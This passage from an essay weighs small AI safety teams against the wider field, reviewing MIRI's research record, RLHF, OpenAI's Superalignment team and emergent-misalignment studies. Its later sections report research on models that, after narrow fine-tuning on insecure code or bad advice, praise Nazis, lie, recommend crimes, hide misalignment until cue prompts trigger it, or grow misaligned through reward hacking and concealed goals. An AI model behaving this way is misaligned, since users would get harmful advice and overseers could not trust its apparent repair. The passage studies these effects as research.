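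Silva's figures are weak support for the 1 percent estimate, because they reflect what conferences publish more than what the field works on. Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk, the topics closest to the catastrophes that the field warns about, have only 28 papers between them, or 1.3 percent. But in McAleese's count, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research, which he lists as specialists in testing AI models, employ 100 people, or about 17 percent of the technical total. With that many staff, they must publish most of their work outside conferences.

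If Dai is right that solving legible problems can do harm, some research should count as negative. The rest of the world's total output could then be below zero, which is less than a team would produce by doing nothing. In that case comparing totals isn't much use, although a donor could still ask what good the next grant would do.

If only a small share of the rest of the world's safety research is relevant, the team can more easily outproduce everyone else, but the problem is harder for anyone to solve in time. At 1 percent, a team of 10 ordinary researchers does well over half of the relevant work, but only 16 people in the world are doing any. At 100 percent, 610 people are working on the problem and the team hardly matters. If Yudkowsky is wrong and the share is high, MIRI is less important but the problem is more likely to be solved.

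Grading a random sample of 200 of the 2,182 papers would be enough to test these estimates. The sample would contain about 20 relevant papers if the share were 10 percent and about 2 if it were 1 percent, a difference that is very unlikely to arise by chance. The graders should include people from MIRI, people from the AI companies, and academics who study present harms, and each group should grade the same 200 papers separately. The groups would probably arrive at different shares, but they would have to identify the papers they disagreed about, and other people could then read those papers.

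## What MIRI's record shows

MIRI is the most direct test of the case for a small team, because it is the team Yudkowsky was arguing for. The test lasted only about eight years, although MIRI dates from 2000. That year Yudkowsky and the other founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins, set out to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent AI would also be more moral. Yudkowsky then decided that this was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to Friendly AI around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly tried to build communities of people who would work on risks from AI. It began full-time technical research only in 2013, and by the end of 2020 its leaders had lost hope in their main research program. During that period, in 2016, Open Philanthropy ran a small exercise to grade MIRI's papers.

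### Staff and money

MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015 and expected to spend up to $2 million in 2016, according to Open Philanthropy. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director at the time, said he would spend no extra time on fundraising if MIRI had $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves. That budget would pay for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones. Another $1.5 million a year would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers, so it probably had around ten, counting both core and supporting researchers. The invented team in the earlier examples is about the same size.

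Money soon stopped being the main limit on MIRI's growth. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy promised to cover about half of MIRI's budget for three years, and that December donations passed the last target of MIRI's annual fundraiser (MIRI 2017). MIRI aimed to hire ten new research staff in 2018 and 2019, but late in 2018 it reported that it had added two. This is what one would expect if the combination of skills Yudkowsky wanted is rare.

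### Trusting a successor

MIRI published its first research agenda in 2014. The agenda covered agent foundations, including the Löbian obstacle.

Imagine an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but is allowed to rewrite its own code. It acts only after proving that the action won't overwrite the file. Before installing a new version of itself that follows the same rule, it has to prove that the new version won't overwrite the file either.

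The old version can't check all of the new version's future actions in advance, because the point of upgrading is that the new version will find proofs the old one hasn't found. It needs a general argument instead: the new version acts only on what it can prove, and whatever it can prove is true. The second half of this argument causes the trouble. If □*P* means "the system can prove *P*," the old version has to prove

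□*P* → *P*

for every statement *P* of the form "this action leaves the file alone." In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a system of this kind can prove □*P* → *P* only if it can prove *P* itself. So the old version can trust a proof that some action is safe only where it could have proved the same thing without the new version's help. It can never give its successor general permission to act on proofs.

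If *P* is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, then □*P* → *P* means that the system never proves a contradiction. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about itself can also prove that 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's more familiar result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

One workaround is to give the old version stronger axioms than the new one, since a strong system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But each successor must then be weaker than the last, until a version can no longer prove its successor reliable. Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a version of this approach in software that checks mathematical proofs. They assumed the existence of a number of extremely large infinite sets, each of which allows one more level of trust. A computer scientist quoted in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers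 from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) thought this was the first system of its type that could support as many levels as the user wanted, but noted that nobody had yet used it on an actual program that updates itself.

An Open Philanthropy advisor objected that any finite number of upgrades might be enough, in which case a designer could just pick a big number. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, answered that MIRI had no plans to run such a system. MIRI wanted to know what the best mathematical models of reasoning were missing, because they couldn't reproduce the trust that people have in their own reasoning most of the time.

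### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

Nobody has calculated the 10^100th decimal digit of π, so one in ten is a sensible probability that it is 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow that answer, because it requires certainty about everything that follows from what one already knows. The digit follows from the definition of π, so the probability has to be 0 or 1. Any AI with limited computing time would face this problem constantly, for example when predicting what another program will do.

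In 2016 MIRI's researchers published two partial solutions. "Inductive Coherence" describes a way to assign probabilities that fit the logical relations between claims. If two claims exclude each other, their probabilities never add up to more than 1, even when nobody knows which claim is true. "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" describes a method that picks up patterns, so after enough digits of π it gives a distant digit the same probability of being 5 as of being 3. According to Soares, the simple ways of doing these two things turned out to be incompatible, and trying to combine them led to logical induction.

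Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues at MIRI solved the problem by imagining a market. Every mathematical statement has a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the ticket's price is the statement's probability. The traders are computer programs that look for mistakes in the prices. If the tickets for the ten possible values of a digit cost $1.20 in total, a trader can sell one of each, pay out $1 on the winner and keep 20 cents. If tickets for 7 keep selling at 15 cents although only a tenth of the digits are 7s, a trader can make money by selling them.

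A logical inductor is a way of setting prices for mathematical statements so that no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Garrabrant and his colleagues showed that a computer can set prices this way. The price of a provable statement then rises toward $1, the price of a disprovable one falls toward zero, and in the meantime the prices come to reflect any pattern that a fast program could have exploited.

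The algorithm is much too slow for practical use, and its guarantees hold only eventually. MIRI didn't mind this much. When a reviewer complained that the algorithm in "Inductive Coherence" was hopelessly slow, Soares replied that the existing ideal theories of prediction can't run on any computer at all, so he considered a very slow algorithm progress.

### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its best work from the previous 18 months, with a preference for work by newer staff because it wanted to know what another hire would add. MIRI submitted four papers and one unpublished result, logical induction. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisors (Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei) and recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Two advisors and one or two outside reviewers read each paper. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey,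 a program officer at Open Philanthropy, judged logical induction, because MIRI hadn't written it up and still wanted to keep it confidential. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

Steinhardt, Amodei and Karnofsky had all argued against MIRI's strategy at the 2013 meeting, and Karnofsky was one of the three people behind the grant decision. Advisors with no history in the dispute would have been better, but in 2016 few people understood the work well enough to judge it.

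The outside reviewers judged whether the arguments were sound, how new the results were, how significant they were for understanding limited reasoners, and how hard they would be for someone else to get. Open Philanthropy suggested answers to the last question, ranging from "a graduate student in my department" working for about a month to a few people in the field working for six months. The advisors instead judged how much progress the results represented on MIRI's agenda, whatever they thought of the agenda, and how much it would help with the risk from AI to get more results like these.

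The outside reviewers' answers varied widely. The reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on trusting successors thought that about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately. But one reviewer of the "Asymptotic Convergence" paper thought that any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive its main results "in a day or two." Another thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write the proof up correctly, and found several gaps in MIRI's version. A professor who had read "Inductive Coherence" called its authors "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities," but was enthusiastic about the general area.

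Open Philanthropy concluded that the papers were technically nontrivial but, with the notable exception of Fallenstein and Kumar's, unimpressive. It compared the reviewed work to what one might expect from "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student over the course of 1-3 years." The advisors thought a supervised student would get substantially more done.

This bears on claim (a), that members of the team do more useful work per person. Seven people wrote the four papers. If they had done nothing else for 18 months, they would have spent 10.5 person-years producing what an unsupervised student could produce in at most three years. They surely did other things too, but for each of them to match the student, they could have spent no more than about 29 percent of their time on the papers, and to be five times as productive, less than 6 percent. That would be hard to believe of papers MIRI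 chose as some of its best, unless the comparison measures the wrong thing.

In an email that Soares attached to his comments, Yudkowsky wrote that usable safety techniques would probably have very simple cores. A reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for five years would read three paragraphs and think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He added that if a MIRI proof looked hard, it was because the researchers were still confused. On this view, the time a student would need to repeat a result is a poor measure of its value, because the difficult part was knowing what to look for. That is often true in mathematics, but anyone could use the same argument to defend a result that is merely easy.

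Open Philanthropy also assessed the agenda itself, and its advisors generally didn't think that solving MIRI's problems was crucial for reducing the risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Open Philanthropy therefore decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have covered much of the funding MIRI needed. It still gave $500,000 for one year because it thought its assessment could be wrong, wanted a greater variety of approaches in the field, and credited MIRI with having written about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001. The grant also partly paid for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

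### MIRI's reply

MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms reasonable. It pointed out that the two least admired papers had led directly to logical induction, so they were steps in the right direction even if nobody could tell from the papers alone. Soares accepted that the proof in one of them was "a bit lax," and a colleague posted corrections.

Soares attributed most of the disagreement to two of his beliefs. He thought that aligning a smarter-than-human AI would be very hard without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and that basic research could influence which kind of AI came first. He also made Yudkowsky's argument from neglect, saying that MIRI's most interesting results came from "picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches," on problems that were an awkward fit for academia.

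Soares had also predicted the reviews. For "Inductive Coherence" he gave a 20 percent chance that outside reviewers would think it good, 60 percent "meh" and 20 percent bad. MIRI told Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. If bad reviews were about equally likely either way, they are very weak evidence that MIRI had not made progress.

But Soares gave the paper on trusting successors only a 10 percent chance of a good outside review, and it did better than all the other papers. The reviewers could evidently recognize good work of an unfamiliar kind, at least when it involved real software and clear writing. So their lack of enthusiasm for the other papers is better evidence than MIRI thought, though still not very strong.

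### Dewey's odds and a larger grant

In 2017 Dewey gave his own view of what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, which included work on the Löbian obstacle and logical induction. He described this research as an attempt to give a complete, principled account of how an AI should reason and make decisions.

He thought there was roughly a 25 percent chance that such an account would apply to advanced AI systems. As far as he knew, nobody had ever used a complete set of axioms, or AIXI, the best-known ideal model, to fix or prevent a problem in a real AI system. He also thought it counted against the work that so few AI researchers supported it. Given both points, he put the chance that mature results would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 20 percent if little other alignment research happened. He was about 75 percent confident that other research was more promising,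 especially training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. That lowered his estimate to around 10 percent.

These are odds that the research would be useful *if it succeeded*, so the chance that MIRI would both succeed and be useful was lower still. But Dewey was glad to fund some of the work, since hardly anyone else would do it and a small chance of something very valuable can be worth the money. He also thought 1 percent was too low an estimate of the chance that MIRI was right, because its staff had thought well about AI risk for years.

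He had one reason to distrust his argument about support. He believed that MIRI's work on decision theory, the study of how to choose well, was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few philosophers had taken it up, which he blamed on poor communication and social barriers. The same problems could have explained the lack of support from computer scientists, but he had spent much more time with the technical advisors and believed that their doubts came from technical knowledge.

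Soares replied that AI had already benefited from basic theory, such as Bayesian probability, and that small design decisions can be very hard to undo. His example was a choice made in the early 1970s about how the programming language C marks the end of text, which was still causing security holes more than forty years later. This is a good example of why early decisions matter, but engineers discovered those holes by using C, whereas Soares wanted to find the mistakes in AI before anyone had built the system.

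That October, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, raising its yearly support from $500,000 to $1.25 million. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (Open Philanthropy, 2017) attributes the grant mainly to a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded as outstanding in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was as excited about MIRI's work. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. Its other advisors remained skeptical on balance.

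### Private research and the turn to policy

MIRI began a new research program in 2017 that involved more engineering, and in November 2018 it decided to "default to nondisclosure on new results" (MIRI, *November 2018 Newsletter*, 2018). MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), by Soares, explained the decision and invited software engineers to join. MIRI worried, as Yudkowsky had in 2013, that its ideas could also help other people build dangerous AI sooner.

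The secrecy policy made MIRI's output almost impossible for outsiders to measure. Its researchers had been forecasting their own progress every year, and Garrabrant took over the job from Soares in MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), but outsiders couldn't check forecasts about research they weren't allowed to see. Other people also couldn't build on secret results, which removed one of the main ways in which ten people can have a large effect. That loss was justified if the secrecy was necessary.

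MIRI kept some of its agent foundations work public. Garrabrant was also preparing a paper with Evan Hubinger and three others, which MIRI listed as "The Inner Alignment Problem." It appeared in 2019 and described how training could produce an AI that pursues a goal of its own and hides this from its overseers. It was probably MIRI's most influential research in those years, and people who study scheming still use its vocabulary.

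In February 2019 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI a further $2,652,500 over two years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2019), bringing the total of its three grants to about $6.9 million. Open Philanthropy said it saw the basic pros and cons of funding MIRI much as before.

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed," because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. This is the most informative verdict in MIRI's record, even though critics had complained that Yudkowsky judged his own work, because he and Soares were the two people most likely to appreciate what MIRI was trying to do and had seen all of the work.

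MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. The main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's leaders had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. Most of its researchers had answered a poll in autumn 2023, and their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. The public had also responded better than MIRI's leaders expected. An article by Yudkowsky in *Time* had been the most visited page on the magazine's site for a week, and the Senate majority leader had asked everyone at a forum on AI, including Bourgon, for their probability of doom.

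In 2013, Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that governments couldn't understand a danger like Friendly AI. Ten years later, MIRI was relying on governments. It no longer believed that a few people could solve the problem, or that any research effort would finish in time without a halt to AI development. One staff member disagreed, writing that research was still MIRI's greater strength and should stay a substantial focus, but with more work that could support regulation.

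MIRI has stayed on this course. When donors questioned it around the end of 2025, an employee said their money had recently paid for the work of its technical governance team and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares. Speaking for himself, he called the book and the agent foundations research clear successes. He thought the big research push had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

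Bourgon also said in the announcement that the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed. If so, claim (b), that MIRI's total output was larger than everyone else's, could still be true but would not mean very much.

### Why the research fell short

One explanation is that the team was too small. If so, a large group working on the same problems should do better, and other small teams should also disappoint. Nobody has tested the first prediction, because few academics took up MIRI's agenda. Team size also doesn't explain MIRI's successes very well. About five people produced logical induction, within months of the two weaker papers, and an outstanding researcher admired it. MIRI could evidently do difficult mathematics with few people, but it couldn't turn the mathematics into a way to make an AI safe.

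MIRI may have been working on the wrong problems. Open Philanthropy's advisors warned in 2016 that the work would be especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the most capable AI systems are all built with deep learning. This explanation is more credible because the advisors made their prediction beforehand, and it implies that equally small teams with better problems could do well. But it doesn't easily explain why MIRI failed again after changing its agenda in 2017. Perhaps the same people's judgment led to both choices, but outsiders know too little about the second program to say.

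Even if MIRI's agenda was wrong, that wouldn't show that the team was bad. By Dewey's estimate, at least nine out of ten excellent teams would fail to produce anything useful by this route. If ten teams took separate approaches, each with a one in ten chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 65 percent. So MIRI's failure is a stronger argument against relying on one small team than against funding several.

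Another explanation, from MIRI's leaders, is that the problem is too hard for anyone to solve in the time available. This excuses their own results, but they had always said the problem was hard, so they didn't invent it as an excuse. If they are right, the much larger efforts at AI companies should also fail at the core of the problem. None of those companies claims to know how to align a superintelligence, but that would also be true if they were halfway to an answer. Someone could disprove MIRI's explanation by solving the problem, but it is very hard to confirm before it is too late.

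Some people think MIRI's most valuable contribution was drawing attention to AI risk. Open Philanthropy wrote that its early conversations with MIRI helped it decide to investigate AI risk. It also credited MIRI with inspiring other researchers and supporting two educational projects. Dewey noticed that AI researchers showed much more interest in problems MIRI had helped pose, such as how to build an AI that accepts correction, than in its work on ideal reasoning. If MIRI caused even a small part of the field's money and people to arrive a year earlier, that was probably more valuable than all its theorems.

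The attention may also have done harm. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made some mainstream researchers reluctant to work on the problem, and Dai thinks MIRI's plan helped start the race to build AGI. MIRI's influence came from this attention, so it doesn't show whether the research fell short because the team was too small, the agenda was wrong or the problem was too hard.

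A detailed account of the program Soares gave up on in 2020 would help separate these explanations. Independent researchers could see whether MIRI had run into a difficulty that would stop anyone, had too few people to finish something promising, or had spent three years on a bad idea. One person in the discussion around the end of 2025 asked for roughly this kind of account, with a list of recent projects and their costs, and the working hours spent on those too dangerous to describe. The employee answered that MIRI wanted the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one exhaustively, and that donors who needed to know exactly what they were buying should give it less.

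## What small teams in AI companies and nonprofits have achieved

MIRI studied how an ideal AI should reason, but AI companies built their systems another way. Small teams that work on the systems companies build are a better test of what a few people can do with a well-chosen problem.

### Learning from human preferences

Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed the method of training on human preferences that OpenAI later used for ChatGPT (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). Of the six researchers, two worked at OpenAI, three worked at DeepMind, and one listed no employer.

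They started from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Normally a programmer writes the rule that gives out the reward. That is easy for a game with a score but hard for a task like cleaning a table. Christiano and colleagues had a second neural network learn the rule from people. A person watches two clips of the system's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The second network then adjusts the rewards it predicts to fit the person's choices. If *R*(A) is the total reward it predicts for clip A, it assumes that the person will prefer A to B with probability

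*e*^*R*(A) / (*e*^*R*(A) + *e*^*R*(B))

The predicted chance that a person prefers clip A is 50 percent if the two clips have equal rewards, and about 73 percent if clip A's reward is one point higher. Meanwhile, the first system keeps learning to collect the predicted reward, and people keep comparing new clips.

With 700 human comparisons between pairs of video clips, the method in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. Teaching a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the researchers' time. One Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labor at the American minimum wage.

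Over the next five years, researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic adapted the method to language models, with written answers in place of video clips. People compare several answers to the same question. Researchers train a reward model to predict those choices, then train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. By the end of 2023, this was a core part of how companies trained assistants such as ChatGPT, according to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023).

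The basic idea was older than the 2017 paper. Christiano and colleagues wrote that they followed the same approach as Riad Akrour's group, which had published versions of it in 2012 and 2014. Another group had used comparisons of short clips in 2012, but the comparisons came from simulated people. These earlier systems were much simpler. Akrour's could control only four continuous quantities, while the 2017 robots had dozens. Christiano's team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's had, with less than ten times the human labor, partly because people can judge a short clip quickly. They also relied on deep reinforcement learning, which other researchers had developed since about 2013. They described their main contribution as making the method work on a larger scale.

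This makes the paper's counterfactual contribution hard to estimate. It came five years after Akrour's 2012 paper, but for much of that time nobody had the tools for the larger version. Once the tools existed, several groups began scaling up related ways of learning a reward. Without its six authors, the same result would probably have come a year or two later.

Whether the result counts as progress on safety depends on which problem one has in mind. The method let people guide a system while judging less than 1 percent of what it did, which is progress on scalable supervision, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. However, people had to keep supervising throughout training. When the comparisons came only from the beginning of training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept the ball in play almost forever.

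But people can guide a system this way only while they can tell good behavior from bad. Jan Leike, the paper's second author, acknowledged this limit in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), where he and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, listed learning from human feedback among the current techniques that would not scale to superintelligence. It is fair to call the 2017 paper progress on aligning the systems people had then and soon afterwards, but it was at most a first step on the problem Yudkowsky cared about.

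### OpenAI's Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team led by Sutskever and Leike to find alignment methods that would work on a superintelligence. It gave the team four years to solve the core technical challenges and promised it 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far. Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027 in the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team hoped to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use huge amounts of computing power to do more of that research.

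Of the teams discussed so far, this one came closest to promising claim (c), solving the problem in time. OpenAI also said that to count as a solution, the team's work would have to convince the machine learning and safety community. That standard is much more public than MIRI's. Yudkowsky would presumably object that this community can't recognize a solution.

The team's best-known result came in December 2023, when twelve OpenAI researchers published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. If an AI writes a million lines of complicated code, no person can reliably judge whether the code is safe. Nobody could test how well people would supervise such a system, because it didn't exist. So Burns and colleagues put a weak model in the place of the human and a stronger model in the place of the superhuman AI. The experiment had three steps:

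1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with many mistakes.
2. They trained a larger model, the student, on those flawed labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the two models the student had recovered:

(student's score − small model's score) / (larger model's best score − small model's score)

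Suppose the small model gets 60 percent of the answers right and the larger one can get 90 percent. A student that gets 75 percent has recovered half of the gap, while one that copied the small model, mistakes included, would recover none of it.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. Students nearly always did better than the models that taught them. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest student recovered about 25 percent of the gap when taught by the smallest model, and nearly 80 percent when the researchers also rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers where they contradicted the labels. The larger model had probably already learned much of what it needed, so the smaller one only had to show it which task to do.

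Results on the other two tasks were weaker. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest teachers, but more than 40 percent when the two models were close in size. When predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 percent. That task is the closest of the three to what companies do to align their models. Burns and colleagues concluded that learning from human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work, and they didn't recommend using any of their methods in practice yet.

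They also gave two reasons the real problem might be harder. A future AI may be very good at predicting what people will say, so it could more easily copy their mistakes. And the larger model had trained on text by people who were better at these tasks than the small model, but there is no text by superhuman writers for a future AI to train on.

Other researchers could continue this work without OpenAI's models, because the experiment works with any pair of a weaker and a stronger model, and the team published its code. Some turned to theory, and *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student must outperform its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. It also gives limits on how well the student can do, which depend mainly on the quality of the teacher and on what the training rewards.

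In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), about six people familiar with the team's work said it never received the promised computing power. They said the company's quarterly budget gave the team far less, and that managers routinely refused its requests for more. One said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or very little until the last. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. In 2026 Tech Brew relayed a report in *The New Yorker* that the team got only 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

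The sources disagreed about when the shortage of computing power began. Five told Kahn that it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Altman soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, which left the team without anyone influential enough to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. It delayed the team's more ambitious ideas.

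OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in May 2024. Leike resigned the same week, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." The company then disbanded the team of about 25 people and gave its members other jobs. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would emphasize rigorous testing of the models it was developing more than theories about future ones. Holmes wrote in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that spreading safety researchers through the research division might have advantages over an isolated team, though he agreed that critics had good reason to be skeptical.

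The team lasted ten months of a planned four years, so its end is weak evidence about whether 25 people could have solved the problem in that time. It is better evidence about the argument from access. A company may give an internal team access to frontier models, but it can also withdraw the team's computing power whenever it sets its budget.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, eight researchers outside the large companies, including Jan Betley and Owain Evans of the nonprofit Truthful AI, showed that fine-tuning a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in general, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples.

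Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security hole without warning of it. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that such misaligned models got only 47.4 percent of the answers right on TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions.

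The group did not need to build a model, because OpenAI lets customers fine-tune GPT-4o for a fee. Its coding requests came from a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, and his colleagues. The two companies had supplied most of the materials, but neither had reported the effect.

How often a fine-tuned model misbehaves depends on its training data and the prompts it gets. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Each model answered 168 unrelated prompts eight times, and 27, 35 and 27 percent of the answers were misaligned.

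OpenAI repeated the result within about four months. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found the same effect with insecure code and with wrong answers in eight other subjects, including law, math and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Wrong answers that sounded plausible caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. The effect also appeared when OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward a model for incorrect answers.

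They also looked for the cause, using a sparse autoencoder, the tool for splitting a network's activity into readable patterns. From its 2.1 million patterns, they selected the thousand whose activity increased most after the bad training. They then strengthened each one in the original model to see whether the model began to misbehave, and picked the ten that controlled the behavior most strongly. One of the ten responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The bad training had apparently taught the model to play a bad character as well as to write bad code.

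This is better evidence than the usual quality scores for sparse autoencoders, because the researchers changed the pattern and watched the behavior change. They also built on other people's ideas, including both sparse autoencoder papers from autumn 2023.

OpenAI's explanation was incomplete. Its later paper, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that the bad training also weakens patterns that normally keep the model well behaved, and that restoring some of them can realign the model.

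### Checking the companies' repairs

This kind of misalignment looked easy to fix at first. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reported that a model misaligned by training on insecure code returned to 0 percent misalignment after training on 120 examples of secure code. Anthropic studied misalignment that grows out of reward hacking and used a different remedy, inoculation prompting, in training its own models. With this method, developers tell the model during training that the bad behavior is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to take on the role of a bad character.

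In April 2026, Dubiński and four colleagues, including Betley and Evans, showed that such repairs can hide the problem. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a question about being bored mentioned a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 percent of the answers were misaligned.

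The results with code were more worrying. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Under standard tests, fewer than 0.4 percent of the model's answers were misaligned, even when 90 percent of the training data was insecure code. But when they asked a model trained on only 20 percent insecure code to format its answers like that code, 22.3 percent were misaligned. Misaligned models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled code, even after training on up to 10,000 examples of good conversation.

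This shows that a score of zero on the standard questions isn't enough to call a model repaired. It doesn't quite show that OpenAI's repair failed, since OpenAI used secure code in that experiment and Dubiński and colleagues used conversation. Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness, because a prompt that resembled the one from training could set off the bad behavior even if it meant the opposite. Training closer to what Anthropic does reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

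The group also corrected its earlier work. The original paper had found no misalignment in models trained on examples where the user asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 had learned from that data, too, to misbehave when the prompt contained certain cues.

Universities and independent researchers have since worked on the same questions with models that anyone can download. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and two colleagues, all at the University of Bonn, tested OpenAI's explanation on four such models. They strengthened single patterns in models that had been behaving well and got misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated those patterns, and found many stories about villains and domination.

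*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) built an open training environment in which models learn to cheat, and reproduced both the misalignment that follows from cheating and the finding that inoculation prompting works against it. The paper also tried to protect a model by first training it on documents that presented cheating as acceptable. The model seemed to absorb the belief but became misaligned anyway. Some of this work needs little hardware. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) used a single graphics chip for low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. Full fine-tuning of the same model took eight larger chips.

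### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. On its website, the company says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence." It plans to make AI more capable while keeping safety ahead of capabilities. Of the four teams, SSI is closest to the one Yudkowsky described in 2013, because it wants to build the AI itself and keeps its work secret.

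Safe Superintelligence (SSI) had about 20 employees when it was raising $2 billion, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. It discouraged employees from naming the company on their LinkedIn profiles, and job candidates had to put their phones in a signal-blocking box before entering the office. By August 2026 it had more than 50 employees, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

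SSI's funding has grown much faster than its staff. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh) cites an estimate from *The Economist* that SSI has raised $8 billion, including $5 billion from the chip maker Nvidia, while Globes put the total at $7 billion. Investors valued the company at $32 billion in April 2025. The higher funding estimate is more than sixty times what philanthropists gave to the whole field of AI safety in 2024, and comes to $160 million for each of SSI's 50 employees. Most of the money will presumably pay for chips, since SSI told Dina (*Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026) that the Nvidia deal would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months.

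Outsiders know almost nothing about what this has produced. SSI had no product in July 2026 and appears to have published no research by that autumn. Sutskever said only that the company was working on neglected aspects of how the human brain works, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. In August, Globes reported an investor's claim that a first model was coming soon.

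The investors' confidence is weak evidence of progress on safety. They may know something the public doesn't, but they would also make money if SSI built a very capable AI that was no safer than anyone else's. There are no results to judge SSI by, so how much someone expects from it will depend on how much they already trust Sutskever.

### How long the small teams led

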